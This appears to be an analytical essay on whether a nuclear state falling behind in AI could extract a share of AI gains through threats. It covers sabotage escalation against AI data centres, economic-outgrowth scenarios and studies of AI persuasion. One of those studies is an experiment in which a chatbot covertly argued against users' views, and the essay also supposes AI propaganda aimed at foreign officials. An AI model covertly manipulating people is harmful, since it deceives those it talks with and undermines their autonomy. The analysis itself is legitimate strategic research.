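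A state also has less reason to give in to a demand when the same punishment backs several others, because giving in to one won't end the threat. Pauly argues that South Africa saw little point in giving up its nuclear programme under sanctions in the 1980s, because the sanctions over apartheid would have continued anyway. Russia's disputes with the West go well beyond AI, so a US government that paid Moscow a share would still face the same nuclear threat over Ukraine. Pauly proposes attaching a separate punishment to each demand, but this is difficult for a state whose only strong source of leverage is its nuclear arsenal.

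Libya is a discouraging example for anyone asked to trust an assurance. In 2003 the United States and Britain worked hard to convince Muammar Qaddafi that giving up Libya's nuclear programme would not invite an attack. He gave it up, and eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow him.

The expected decline of the laggard's threat eases one commitment problem and worsens the other. A leader confident that the threat will fade has less to fear from paying once, because a weaker threat will back any later demands. But the laggard should be very reluctant to accept instalments, because the leader will have less reason to keep paying as the threat fades.

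### What the laggard should ask for

The laggard could instead demand a single payment. The leader would pay anything less than 4.8 today to remove a risk worth 4.8, whereas six yearly payments would cost it only 3 in total. But it would pay that much only if it believed the laggard would not threaten it again, and next year the same threat would still be worth 3.4. A laggard that could not convincingly promise to stop would have to accept less.

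Several researchers have proposed ways for states to share AI benefits, though not in response to threats. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examines the options. A summary with the same title, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, groups them into sharing resources, access and profits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about the billions of people, especially in poorer countries, who might otherwise gain nothing. *Sharing the AI Windfall* is closer to the laggard's case, since it treats money or monitored access to unreleased models as something Washington could offer in return for agreements on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also reviews proposals that combine safety rules with shared benefits.

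A transfer made under threat would have to take one of the same forms, and some of these would be much more likely than others to last as the threat faded.

| What the laggard receives | How the leader could undo it later | What the laggard would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Cash now | Freeze any accounts within its reach | Whatever it had moved or spent |
| Chips and data centres on its own soil | Withhold repairs, software and newer chips | The hardware, until it wears out or becomes obsolete |
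| Ownership stakes | Dilute, tax or confiscate them | The proceeds of any shares it had sold |
| Access to the leader's models | Switch it off | Whatever it had built with them |
| Yearly payments | Stop paying | The payments already made |
| Votes and vetoes | Ignore or repeal them | The effects of past votes |

Even a cash payment is safe only if the recipient controls the account. Pauly recounts that in September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue moved from South Korea to Qatar, which was to oversee its release. Iran had not used any of it when Hamas attacked Israel the next month. A laggard would therefore want payment in goods or in gold held in its own vaults.

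Chips would also slow the laggard's decline. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because doing so may save it from attack. European powers once did something similar, called "compensation", when a state that had gained territory let its rivals gain some too. If the leader's companies owned the data centres on the laggard's soil, the laggard could also threaten to seize them if the payments stopped. Schelling mentions a cruder version. The terms imposed on Arab tribesmen after coercive bombing included a fine and hostages, who were apparently held partly so that the terms could be enforced without more bombing. But the chips would also strengthen a government that had just made a nuclear threat, so the leader might prefer to pay in money.

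Access to the leader's models could leave the laggard worse off. Pauly gives the example of Hawaii, then an independent kingdom, which made a trade deal with the United States in 1876. Hawaiian sugar growers came to depend on American buyers, and when the deal was due for renewal, the United States used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. A laggard whose hospitals and ministries ran on the leader's AI would be exposed to the same kind of pressure.

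A vote or veto is the only item in the table with which the laggard might stop the decline altogether, although the leader could ignore it once it no longer feared the laggard. If the veto covered missile defence or the largest AI systems, the laggard could use it to preserve its nuclear threat, and that threat would in turn discourage the leader from ignoring the veto. The leader would see this too and resist a veto much harder than a payment. Because governments can later withhold wealth they have agreed to share with citizens, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving each person a key to a portion of computing power that only that person can activate. Two states could copy the idea, but a leader with its own chip supply could build new data centres that don't need the laggard's keys.

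AI might eventually make promises between states easier to keep. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests treaties arbitrated by an AI system that both sides understand and that has enough authority to enforce its rulings. He adds that we are a long way from systems that states could trust with this role. Delaney considers whether the leader could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any replacement system that lacks this rule. The leader could train them to protect a payment in the same way. Delaney doubts that the leader would restrict itself so tightly, and finds it hard to imagine any promise that would bind a state no longer swayed by normal international pressure.

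### Why a laggard might act early

Cotton-Barratt considers an "AI takeoff", a period in which AI automates scientific and technical research and the pace of change rises sharply. States mostly keep their promises today because a state that cheats can be punished the next time they deal with each other. A state that had pulled far enough ahead might be beyond punishment. Its rivals could foresee this and conclude that they had no better choice than to start a war before it happened. If everyone expected the leader to be able to disarm its rivals in five years, the pressure on them to act would begin much sooner. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also applies Fearon's theory to AI. It finds a significant risk of war in the run-up to one state's gaining superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at almost everything, mainly because of commitment problems.

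This would apply even if the leader were not planning an attack. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger. A state that falls behind in AI has the same reason to fear a rival's peaceful dominance.

A laggard that fears a bad peace does not necessarily have a reason to launch a nuclear attack. In the worked example, the laggard would lose 50 by submitting to conquest and 100 in a nuclear war. If peaceful dominance were as bad as conquest, the laggard would accept up to a 50% risk of war to prevent it, but it would not choose a certain war. This agrees with what Powell's condition implies when war destroys half or more of what is at stake. Expected decline therefore gives the laggard a reason to start a dangerous crisis soon. A deliberate attack becomes more plausible when the people deciding would lose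 everything either way. For example, a dictator who expects to fall from power and die may count dominance as a loss of 100. Cotton-Barratt lists leaders whose interests differ from their country's as one path to war, along with national pride and error under stress.

Acting early has a serious drawback for a laggard that wants a share. While its threat is strong, the AI gains are still small and uncertain, and by the time they are large, its threat may be weak. It therefore needs to use its threat now to secure a claim on future income. Ownership stakes, yearly payments and treaty rights are all such claims, and all depend on the leader's goodwill later. Cash and chips delivered now are safer, but the leader can hand over only what it has today or can borrow.

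Cotton-Barratt recommends negotiating early over how to share the power that AI brings as well as its benefits, partly because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. A lasting slowdown in AI progress would also help by making each year's shift in power smaller. A temporary pause could make those shifts larger if progress afterwards were more explosive.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

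The laggard might also attack the source of its decline, the leader's AI projects. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. In this standoff, any state that tries to gain a monopoly of power through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

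The sabotage could begin with spying and tampering that makes a training run produce a poor model. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, then to missiles fired at data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that major powers are already in this position, because large data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building them underground could take three to five times as long. They present MAIM as a description of how states will behave and deny that they are calling for attacks. Delaney's list of possible actions includes nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

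A threat is deterrent if it is meant to keep a rival from starting a project that would let it dominate the threatening state, and compellent if it is meant to make the rival stop a project it has already started or let inspectors in. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would support a demand for inspections. Sabotage itself is plain force, because a state that can wreck a training run can delay the leader without its consent.

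The laggard can make a threat to attack data centres believable much more easily than a nuclear one. It can start with minor damage and continue until the leader responds, which is how Schelling thought compellence usually has to work. The attack also damages the thing in dispute, so the leader can easily guess what the laggard wants. Most importantly, the laggard loses less by carrying it out. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a serious attack would bring retaliation with a loss of 3 for the laggard, plus a 3% risk of nuclear war, an expected loss of another 3. The total expected loss would be 6, compared with a loss of 50 from being dominated, so the attack would be worthwhile if it had more than a 12% chance of working.

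Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that sabotage lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can usually see it coming and tell who launched it. AI progress comes in small steps, some perhaps hidden, and no single step clearly calls for an attack. Sabotage may also fail, since companies can rebuild data centres or train their models elsewhere. The leading state can also deter the saboteur. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Negotiating under threat of sabotage could also look to the American public like giving in to blackmail.

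In a comment beneath the article, a defender of MAIM suggests that states could draw the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without humans. Such an effort would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Delaney, writing alone, adds that vague lines can deter too. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do to be shot down, yet Russia would probably intrude more if it were sure NATO would not respond. Early, minor attacks could also show the leading state where the limits lie.

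These replies deal fairly well with the complaint about unclear lines. They are weaker on retaliation, and the laggard's whole calculation depends on it. If a serious attack carried a 30% risk of nuclear war instead of 3%, the laggard's expected loss from attacking would be 33, and the attack would need about a two-in-three chance of success to be worthwhile. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American AI enough to cause at least six months' delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down, which gives about a 25% chance of all three. These are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that a laggard should not count on MAIM even to obtain a halt.

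### Could sabotage earn a share?

A share is harder to get than a halt. In the example, the laggard would lose 6 by making the serious attack, so the attack is worth making to prevent a loss of 50 but not to gain a payment worth 5. The leader could work this out and refuse to pay. A threat of a covert cyberattack would be more credible because the laggard would lose less by carrying it out, but its secrecy would make it a poor means of extortion. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives an attacker cover. A leader that had paid and then saw a run fail could not tell whether the laggard had broken its word, another state had attacked or its own engineers had made a mistake. Paying Russia would also do nothing to hold back China.

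The laggard has a deeper difficulty if it fears dominance. In return for a share, it would let the project go ahead, and the project would then free the leader from having to pay. A promise of yearly payments would therefore be worth little, whatever the sum. A halt to the project avoids this problem because it preserves the nuclear threat that made the leader agree to it. The laggard can also offer to halt its own AI work in return, if it has any worth halting, and Delaney thinks this would make Washington more willing to agree.

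The state making the threat could perhaps sell the leader permission to expand its computing capacity in small steps. Before each step, the leader would hand over money and enough chips to keep the balance of power from shifting far. If either side cheated, the other would lose one instalment and still have most of its leverage. Powell's condition implies that the steps must be small compared with what both sides save by avoiding a war. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine something similar at the end of their standoff, a slow and jointly supervised development of superintelligence with "negotiated benefit-sharing". Such an arrangement would need inspections that both sides trusted, and a leader that could not protect its data centres and go ahead alone.

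## Scenario studies of a leader that dominates without attacking

A leader that can go ahead alone does not need to bargain for the laggard's permission, and it may not need to fight either. No state has yet used AI to overtake its rivals in this way, so researchers have to study the possibility through scenarios. They state assumptions about the technology and about what governments want, then work out what would follow. A scenario can show that each step could lead to the next, but not that the whole path is likely. If a scenario requires five events, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, it has about a one-in-three chance of coming true, though vivid details tend to make it seem more probable.

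*The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, sets out five scenarios that range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose them partly because they were thought-provoking and different from one another, so that officials could test policies against them. It consulted experts and borrowed from other projects, including work by the research institute RAND that ties technical breakthroughs to particular military situations. Scenarios of peaceful dominance can be used to test nuclear threats in a similar way.

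### A leader that outgrows everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines how a country might dominate the world economically without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm.

Economies have mostly grown at fairly steady percentage rates. If one country's output is eight times another's and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks AI could change this. Once machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on making more workers, which produce more output, which pays for still more workers. The growth rate then rises as the economy gets bigger. Davidson's equation is

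Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback. At any moment the country's growth rate is k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose k is 0.01, time is measured in years, and the leader starts with an output of 1.0 and the laggard with 0.8. The two countries do not trade or copy each other's technology. The numbers are again only illustrative.

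| Year | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Laggard's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 40% |
| 80 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 31% |
| 90 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 22% |
| 99 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 3.7% |

By year 99 the laggard is almost five times as rich as at the start, and it has suffered no attack to which it could respond with its arsenal. It has more to lose in a nuclear war than ever before, so if it cares only about how much it has, it has a stronger reason to keep the peace. It has a grievance only if it cares about its relative position. It has good reason to care, because a leader with 26 times its output can pay for armies and missile defences that the laggard cannot match.

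Most of the lagging state's relative decline comes late. Its share falls by only four percentage points in the first fifty years, which it could easily blame on its own government's mistakes, and then by eighteen in the last nine years. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence would have very little time left to make a threat.

The equation cannot hold indefinitely, because it makes the leader's output infinite in year 100. Davidson's argument requires only that growth become very fast for a while. For one country to produce nearly everything, its output would have to double every couple of years, and Davidson thinks physical limits may allow it to double in weeks. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

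Davidson then considers four objections. One is that countries which trade heavily grow as a single economy. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, cut itself off, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson finds it plausible that a leader could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson reckons a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The 70% figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

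No country is self-sufficient, and advanced chips in particular depend on work done in many places. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that started with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its output soon doubled every year, it would recover quickly. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

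The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion, the spread of technology through trade, imitation and theft. A country behind the frontier can copy the leader's discoveries. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. AI companies also want foreign customers, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI systems might therefore end up teaching German workers to build robots in German factories, and to prevent this Washington would have to block sales that make Americans richer.

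The remaining objection is that outgrowing others would set a precedent that part of the winning group could use against the rest. If a hundred people had equal shares of the economy, fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine, but then twenty-six of the fifty-one could do the same to the other twenty-five. People who foresaw this might never join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a single country, whose government can keep its economy from splitting, or a bloc with a shared ideology.

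Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. In the most likely version, an American-led bloc extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A leader might then make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

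Because the leader must block diffusion, the laggard has more to object to than the equation implies. Growth itself involves no specific act to forbid, but withholding technology involves licences, sanctions and lists of banned products, which the laggard can demand that the leader drop. If the leader doesn't try to withhold technology, diffusion will probably bring the laggard some of the gains without any threat. Davidson deliberately leaves out whether other countries would intervene by force, so the model cannot show that a nuclear threat against export controls would fail. But such a threat would be less believable than one against an invasion, because losing access to chips is a far smaller loss than losing independence.

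The gains might also go to a company, which Davidson considers unlikely but surprisingly plausible. To dominate, a company with a monopoly on the best AI would have to build more factories and machines than the rest of the world owns, which Davidson values at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion worth and its machines could double their number every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. A laggard could still threaten the company's home government, but that government might not control the gains.

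### Persuading the people who would give the order

A leader could also try to change what the laggard's officials want. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an online forum, covers several ways a state far ahead in AI might overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It argues that such a state is unlikely to be sure enough of destroying every weapon, or to build a complete missile defence quickly enough. The essay's alternative is "escalation management", weakening the rival through persuasion and small steps so that it never decides to launch.

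The essay's example is an American push for Taiwan's independence. The United States would use its AI wealth to gradually build overwhelming conventional forces, and use sophisticated propaganda to convince the Chinese elite that a war over Taiwan would end in an embarrassing defeat. China would keep all its warheads, but its officials would believe resistance was pointless before the crisis came.

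Persuasion is hard to deter because, if it succeeds, the people who would have to carry out the threat no longer want to. A nuclear threat could therefore apply only to attempts that failed or were exposed in time, and the harm from those might look slight. Governments also try to persuade each other every day, so the laggard would have to specify which kinds of persuasion it forbids.

AI systems are already very good at persuasion in experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. Among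 people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

The advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. The AI systems averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. A minister reading a two-page letter from the leader's ambassador would get less information, more slowly, even if an AI wrote the letter.

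A persuader also needs the other person to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the topic has to come up on its own. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot, first for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. This moved opinion on a concrete proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

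After five weeks of the covert campaign, only a third of the participants in that group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics story to the platform, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. This limited exposure explains only part of the campaign's weak effect. On the researchers' broader measure of opinion, the campaign had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. If all of that came from the 60% who saw it mentioned, the effect on them was about 0.057, less than a sixth of the open conversation's 0.36. The evidence for AI persuasion is even weaker outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no sign that AI's superhuman results in studies have carried over to real-world persuasion.

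An official, though, would give a chatbot more chances to persuade than a voter would. Basic income seldom comes up in ordinary life, but an official who drafts papers on missile defence with the leader's chatbot raises the subject all day, so the chatbot could supply almost unlimited information about it. Officials may also be harder to persuade. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled views on it, whereas a defence ministry has had settled views on national survival for decades and knows who made the chatbot. A prudent laggard would keep the leader's systems well away from its nuclear decisions.

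*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that AI persuasion will be very effective against people without AI help, but that AI advisers could protect them. Officials would trust their own advisers more than the AI trying to persuade them, and the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. China can build such advisers itself. Russia, which according to the essay has almost no ability to compete in AI, might have to borrow them from China and would then have to trust a foreign power's AI.

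On this evidence, a leader might use its AI to persuade many foreigners on questions they were willing to discuss openly with it. There is much less reason to believe that the leader could persuade a nuclear government not to defend what that government considers vital, and neither experiment tested this.

### Slices too small for a nuclear reply

Salami tactics need no exceptional powers of persuasion. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, treats each slice as a *fait accompli*, a gain that one side takes, leaving the other to accept it or try to reverse it. According to Maass, the tactics are most appealing when retaliation would be costly, reversal is unlikely, the individual gains are easy to take, the state taking them can calm fears that it will take more, and there is more to take. The United States exploited these conditions to annex Florida in the early nineteenth century, and Maass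 sees something similar in Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine in the 2000s and 2010s.

An AI leader could meet all five without deploying soldiers. Suppose one of the laggard's old allies moves its ministries, power grid and air defences onto the leader's AI systems. The laggard loses influence, but the ally made the choice and does not want to reverse it. The leader can say, perhaps truthfully, that it is only selling a product. Once the contract is running, the laggard's demand changes from "do not sign" to "cancel it", which is compellence.

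Nuclear weapons may even make such moves safer. Under what writers on strategy call the *stability–instability paradox*, the more confident two states are that neither will start a nuclear war, the freer each may feel to start smaller conflicts. The laggard can use this freedom too, but the side with more money and better conventional forces tends to win contests below the nuclear threshold, and AI would give the leader both. The paradox assumes that the two sides can keep a small conflict small, but the accidents and misread manoeuvres that Schelling describes suggest they may not be able to.

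Goldstein and Salib use the paradox to distinguish losses that a nuclear arsenal can prevent from those it cannot. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States' existence and Washington would not risk a Russian counterstrike over it. Nuclear powers generally keep their weapons out of proxy wars, in which they back opposing sides without fighting each other directly, and the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win. A state with far superior AI could therefore start proxy wars with impunity. Goldstein and Salib point out that war might become more common worldwide without greatly raising the risk of all-out nuclear war, as long as that state did not invade countries whose arsenals still worked. Schram likewise observes that the nuclear peace has never meant that states can credibly deter every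 change they dislike.

The losses can still add up. Suppose each step takes 1% of whatever position the laggard has left, and the laggard would lose everything in a nuclear war. After 69 steps it has lost about half of its original position (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). In the earlier example, the laggard's loss was 50 from conquest and 100 from nuclear war, so the 69 steps have done as much damage as a conquest. The laggard would have accepted up to a 50% risk of nuclear war to prevent a conquest, but it would accept at most a 1% risk to prevent any one of the steps.

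A laggard could try to draw a nuclear red line at some point before the leader becomes dominant. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) discusses a closely related case, in which middle powers with large nuclear arsenals threaten to use them to stop dangerous AI development. It concludes that red lines imposed on an uncooperative state would have to be "both hazy and terminal", which would make the deterrence "exceedingly shaky". A line is hazy when nobody can say exactly which model, data centre or contract crosses it, and terminal when the response is a nuclear attack, with no smaller step to try first.

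A vague red line is tolerable, and so is a threat whose only response is nuclear war, as long as the two aren't combined. A state can threaten nuclear war over an invasion because everyone can recognise an invasion. A vague line, like NATO's for Russian aircraft, can work if mild early responses show where it lies. A state with a vague line and no response short of nuclear war must either start that war over a disputed violation or let the violation pass, and each one it lets pass makes its next threat harder to believe.

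"Terminal" is somewhat too strong. A laggard can give a warning short of a launch, either by gradually raising the risk of war through brinkmanship or by responding with sabotage. Amadori and colleagues' scenarios also rest on demanding assumptions: states do not cooperate to prevent dangerous AI, the best AI produces the fastest improvements in AI, and the resulting lead turns into overwhelming military power. The haziness does not depend on these assumptions. It would trouble a laggard at least as much if AI progressed slowly, since each change would be even harder to notice.

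### Finding the threshold, and drawing a line at the total

Salami tactics are dangerous for the leading state as well, because it doesn't know where its rival's nuclear threshold is. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the decision to escalate often depends on arbitrary perceptions of regime survival, domestic politics and even personal honour. A ruler may tolerate a great deal and then react violently to a minor insult. To manage this risk, the leading state would need AI that could accurately simulate or manipulate the decisions of a particular group of frightened people.

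Small risks also accumulate over many steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of setting off a nuclear war, the risk over 69 steps is about 7%. If the chance is 1%, the total is 50%. The leader in the earlier example valued conquest at 50 and would have accepted a risk of about 33% for it. If half of the laggard's position is worth as much to the leader as conquest was, the leader should take all 69 steps only if each carries a risk below about 0.6%. Intelligence services probably could not distinguish 0.1% from 1%, so a cautious leader might leave the laggard alone even though no single slice is worth a war.

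The leader can reduce this danger by pausing after each step, watching the reaction and returning to ordinary trade for a year. It can also choose steps that do not look like moves against the laggard. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore protects the laggard best against steps plainly aimed at it, such as interference with its satellites or submarines, and very little against the growth of the leader's economy.

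The laggard could also set its red line by its cumulative losses, rather than judging each slice separately. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States might reassure other countries about its use of AI, notes that adversaries could accept the risk of escalation to nuclear war to avoid an existential threat to their sovereignty. A government that would accept no more than a 1% risk of nuclear war over any one contract might accept a much higher risk if it thought it was losing its independence.

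Resistance does not bring back what the laggard has already lost, so past losses alone are a poor reason to fight over the next step. After 22 steps the laggard has about 80 of its original 100, and the twenty-third threatens only 1% of that. But if the laggard expects that giving way now means giving way every time until it has 50 left, standing firm protects 30 of the remaining 80, and it would accept a risk of up to 30/80, or 37.5%. The line is credible to the extent that the laggard expects the steps to continue and believes that a stand would end them. This is why a leader gains so much from calming fears of further steps, and why Maass's fourth condition may matter more than the others in this case.

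The laggard must also convince itself that the end of the process would be terrible. Sam Winter-Levy said in the 80,000 Hours interview that states know what nuclear war looks like but are hugely uncertain about life after another state wins the race to advanced AI, which might not be so bad. Generals who would fight to keep foreign troops out of the capital may disagree about whether a falling share of world output justifies risking the capital's destruction. A leading state that was generous, or merely seemed harmless, would make such disagreement more likely.

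This makes a cumulative line more convincing against some kinds of loss than others. A laggard whose early-warning satellites had failed one after another would have a fairly clear idea of what came next. The leader would find a nuclear ultimatum much harder to believe if the laggard's exports had declined for ten years while its people became richer.

### A thousandfold economic advantage

Even enormous economic growth may give the leader less control over other states than the scenarios suggest. Winter-Levy pointed out in the same interview that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet have very limited ability to make it do things it does not want to do on matters it cares about. Winter-Levy was similarly unimpressed by the record of sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states.

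North Korea is a serious problem for any argument that infers domination directly from economic size. In the worked version of Davidson's model, the leader's output was only 26 times the laggard's in year 99. North Korea faces a far larger gap today and has not submitted.

It is uncertain how much of this is due to nuclear weapons. North Korea defied the United States and South Korea for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had artillery within range of Seoul and support from China, on which it still depends for oil. Winter-Levy also notes that the United States failed to impose its political preferences in Vietnam and on the Taliban despite clear technological superiority. Neither opponent had nuclear weapons. Weak states can evidently be very hard to coerce even without nuclear weapons, although an arsenal should make invading them much less tempting.

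The comparison of national incomes shows that a poor nuclear state can keep its autonomy, in the sense that richer enemies cannot dictate to it. Such a state may still have very little leverage, which is the ability to make the other side do something. South Korea continued to get richer after 2006, and the North's arsenal did not stop it. The thousandfold gap is a measure of how much wealth accumulated next door without being shared. The comparison cannot settle whether North Korea's weapons have ever earned it a payment.

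North Korea's autonomy might not last against a leader with very advanced AI. The United States is now ahead of North Korea mostly in ordinary wealth, which has not given it a reliable way to find and destroy every North Korean missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disempower, because they have fewer warheads, fewer ways to deliver them and more dependence on outside suppliers. According to the essay, the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, since China could use its own AI to keep improving its forces. Russia falls in between. Its arsenal is huge, but its economy and its other military assets could become obsolete, leaving it with only the "binary and unreliable influence of nuclear weapons". The essay concludes that a nuclear deterrent gives a state time, which is of little use if the state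 cannot develop or deploy AI in the meantime.

A state that cannot keep up in the AI race might back a superpower that can, a strategy Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". The weaker state hopes that its patron will win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then respect its client's sovereignty. The client has no recourse if the patron breaks its word.

Forethought's newsletter proposes a more ambitious plan for middle powers, mainly friendly democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. They would seek access to the best AI by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies, becoming valuable customers and supporting American foreign policy. If Washington still refused them access, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. They would also keep any second-strike capability they have, without intending to use it, to strengthen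 a separate demand that the leader build its superintelligence to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty.

Under that last arrangement the leader could still outgrow everyone. The middle powers would lose relative power, but their citizens could be very rich in absolute terms and live free from American interference. The plan favours the states that are falling behind, yet it relies on nuclear weapons to protect their sovereignty, not to win them a share of the gains. Their access to the gains would depend on chips, money and alliances, and Russia has much less of all three to offer.

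## The historical record of nuclear compellent threats

No nuclear-armed state has yet demanded a share of AI gains. Political scientists have counted how often other demands made under threat succeeded, but their counts support different conclusions about whether nuclear weapons make success more likely.

### Threats by nuclear and non-nuclear states

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) argue in *Standoffs* that nuclear weapons are poor tools of coercion, and test this view on 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. They count an episode if one state demanded a material change in the status quo from another and threatened military force, in words or by moving troops. They exclude demands between states already at war, so the data leave out the atomic bombing of Japan. Because several states sometimes made a demand together, the 210 episodes contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger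 had nuclear weapons in about a fifth of these pairs.

A threat counts as a success only if the target voluntarily met all the demands without the challenger using force. The American-led ultimatum to Iraq to leave Kuwait is therefore a failure, even though the war that followed drove Iraq out. On this measure, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and other challengers 32%. Nuclear-armed challengers facing targets without nuclear weapons did worst, at 16%.

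These figures show no nuclear advantage, but they don't establish that owning nuclear weapons makes threats less likely to succeed. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, past conflicts, the stakes and displays of force, the estimated success rate was 29% with nuclear weapons and 41% without, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. They got similar results when they compared the sizes of arsenals, when they counted partial compliance as success, and when they allowed force that killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side.

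The 20% nuclear success rate also rests on only ten successful pairs, from seven crises. Three of those pairs come from 1994, when France, Britain and the United States jointly demanded that Bosnian Serb forces withdraw their heavy artillery from Sarajevo. Two more are the Soviet threats to Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956, when both countries called off an attack on Egypt. Downes and Glaser count Suez as a failure because scholars almost unanimously credit American economic pressure for the retreat. Reclassifying those two pairs would lower the nuclear success rate to about 16%.

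### Why studies of crises find the opposite

Other researchers have counted crises instead of threats and found an advantage for nuclear states. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), examined 79 pairs of states in 36 crises that involved at least one nuclear power. According to Downes and Glaser, they found that a nuclear state was more likely to prevail over a non-nuclear one, but that this advantage shrank or vanished when both sides had nuclear weapons.

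In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig studied only crises between nuclear powers (20 crises, involving 52 pairs of states) and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He explains this through brinkmanship, arguing that a state that would suffer less than its opponent in a nuclear war will run a higher risk of one.

Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin (2023), in *The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority*, also analysed crisis data and found that the link between a larger arsenal and victory weakens as the gap between the two arsenals grows. They reason that a state with few warheads will usually stay out of a crisis with a great nuclear power. If it enters one anyway, it probably cares a lot about the outcome and will raise the risk of war to get its way, while the great power may have much less at stake. Among states that might fall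 behind in AI, this effect would help China or North Korea more than Russia, whose arsenal is about as large as America's.

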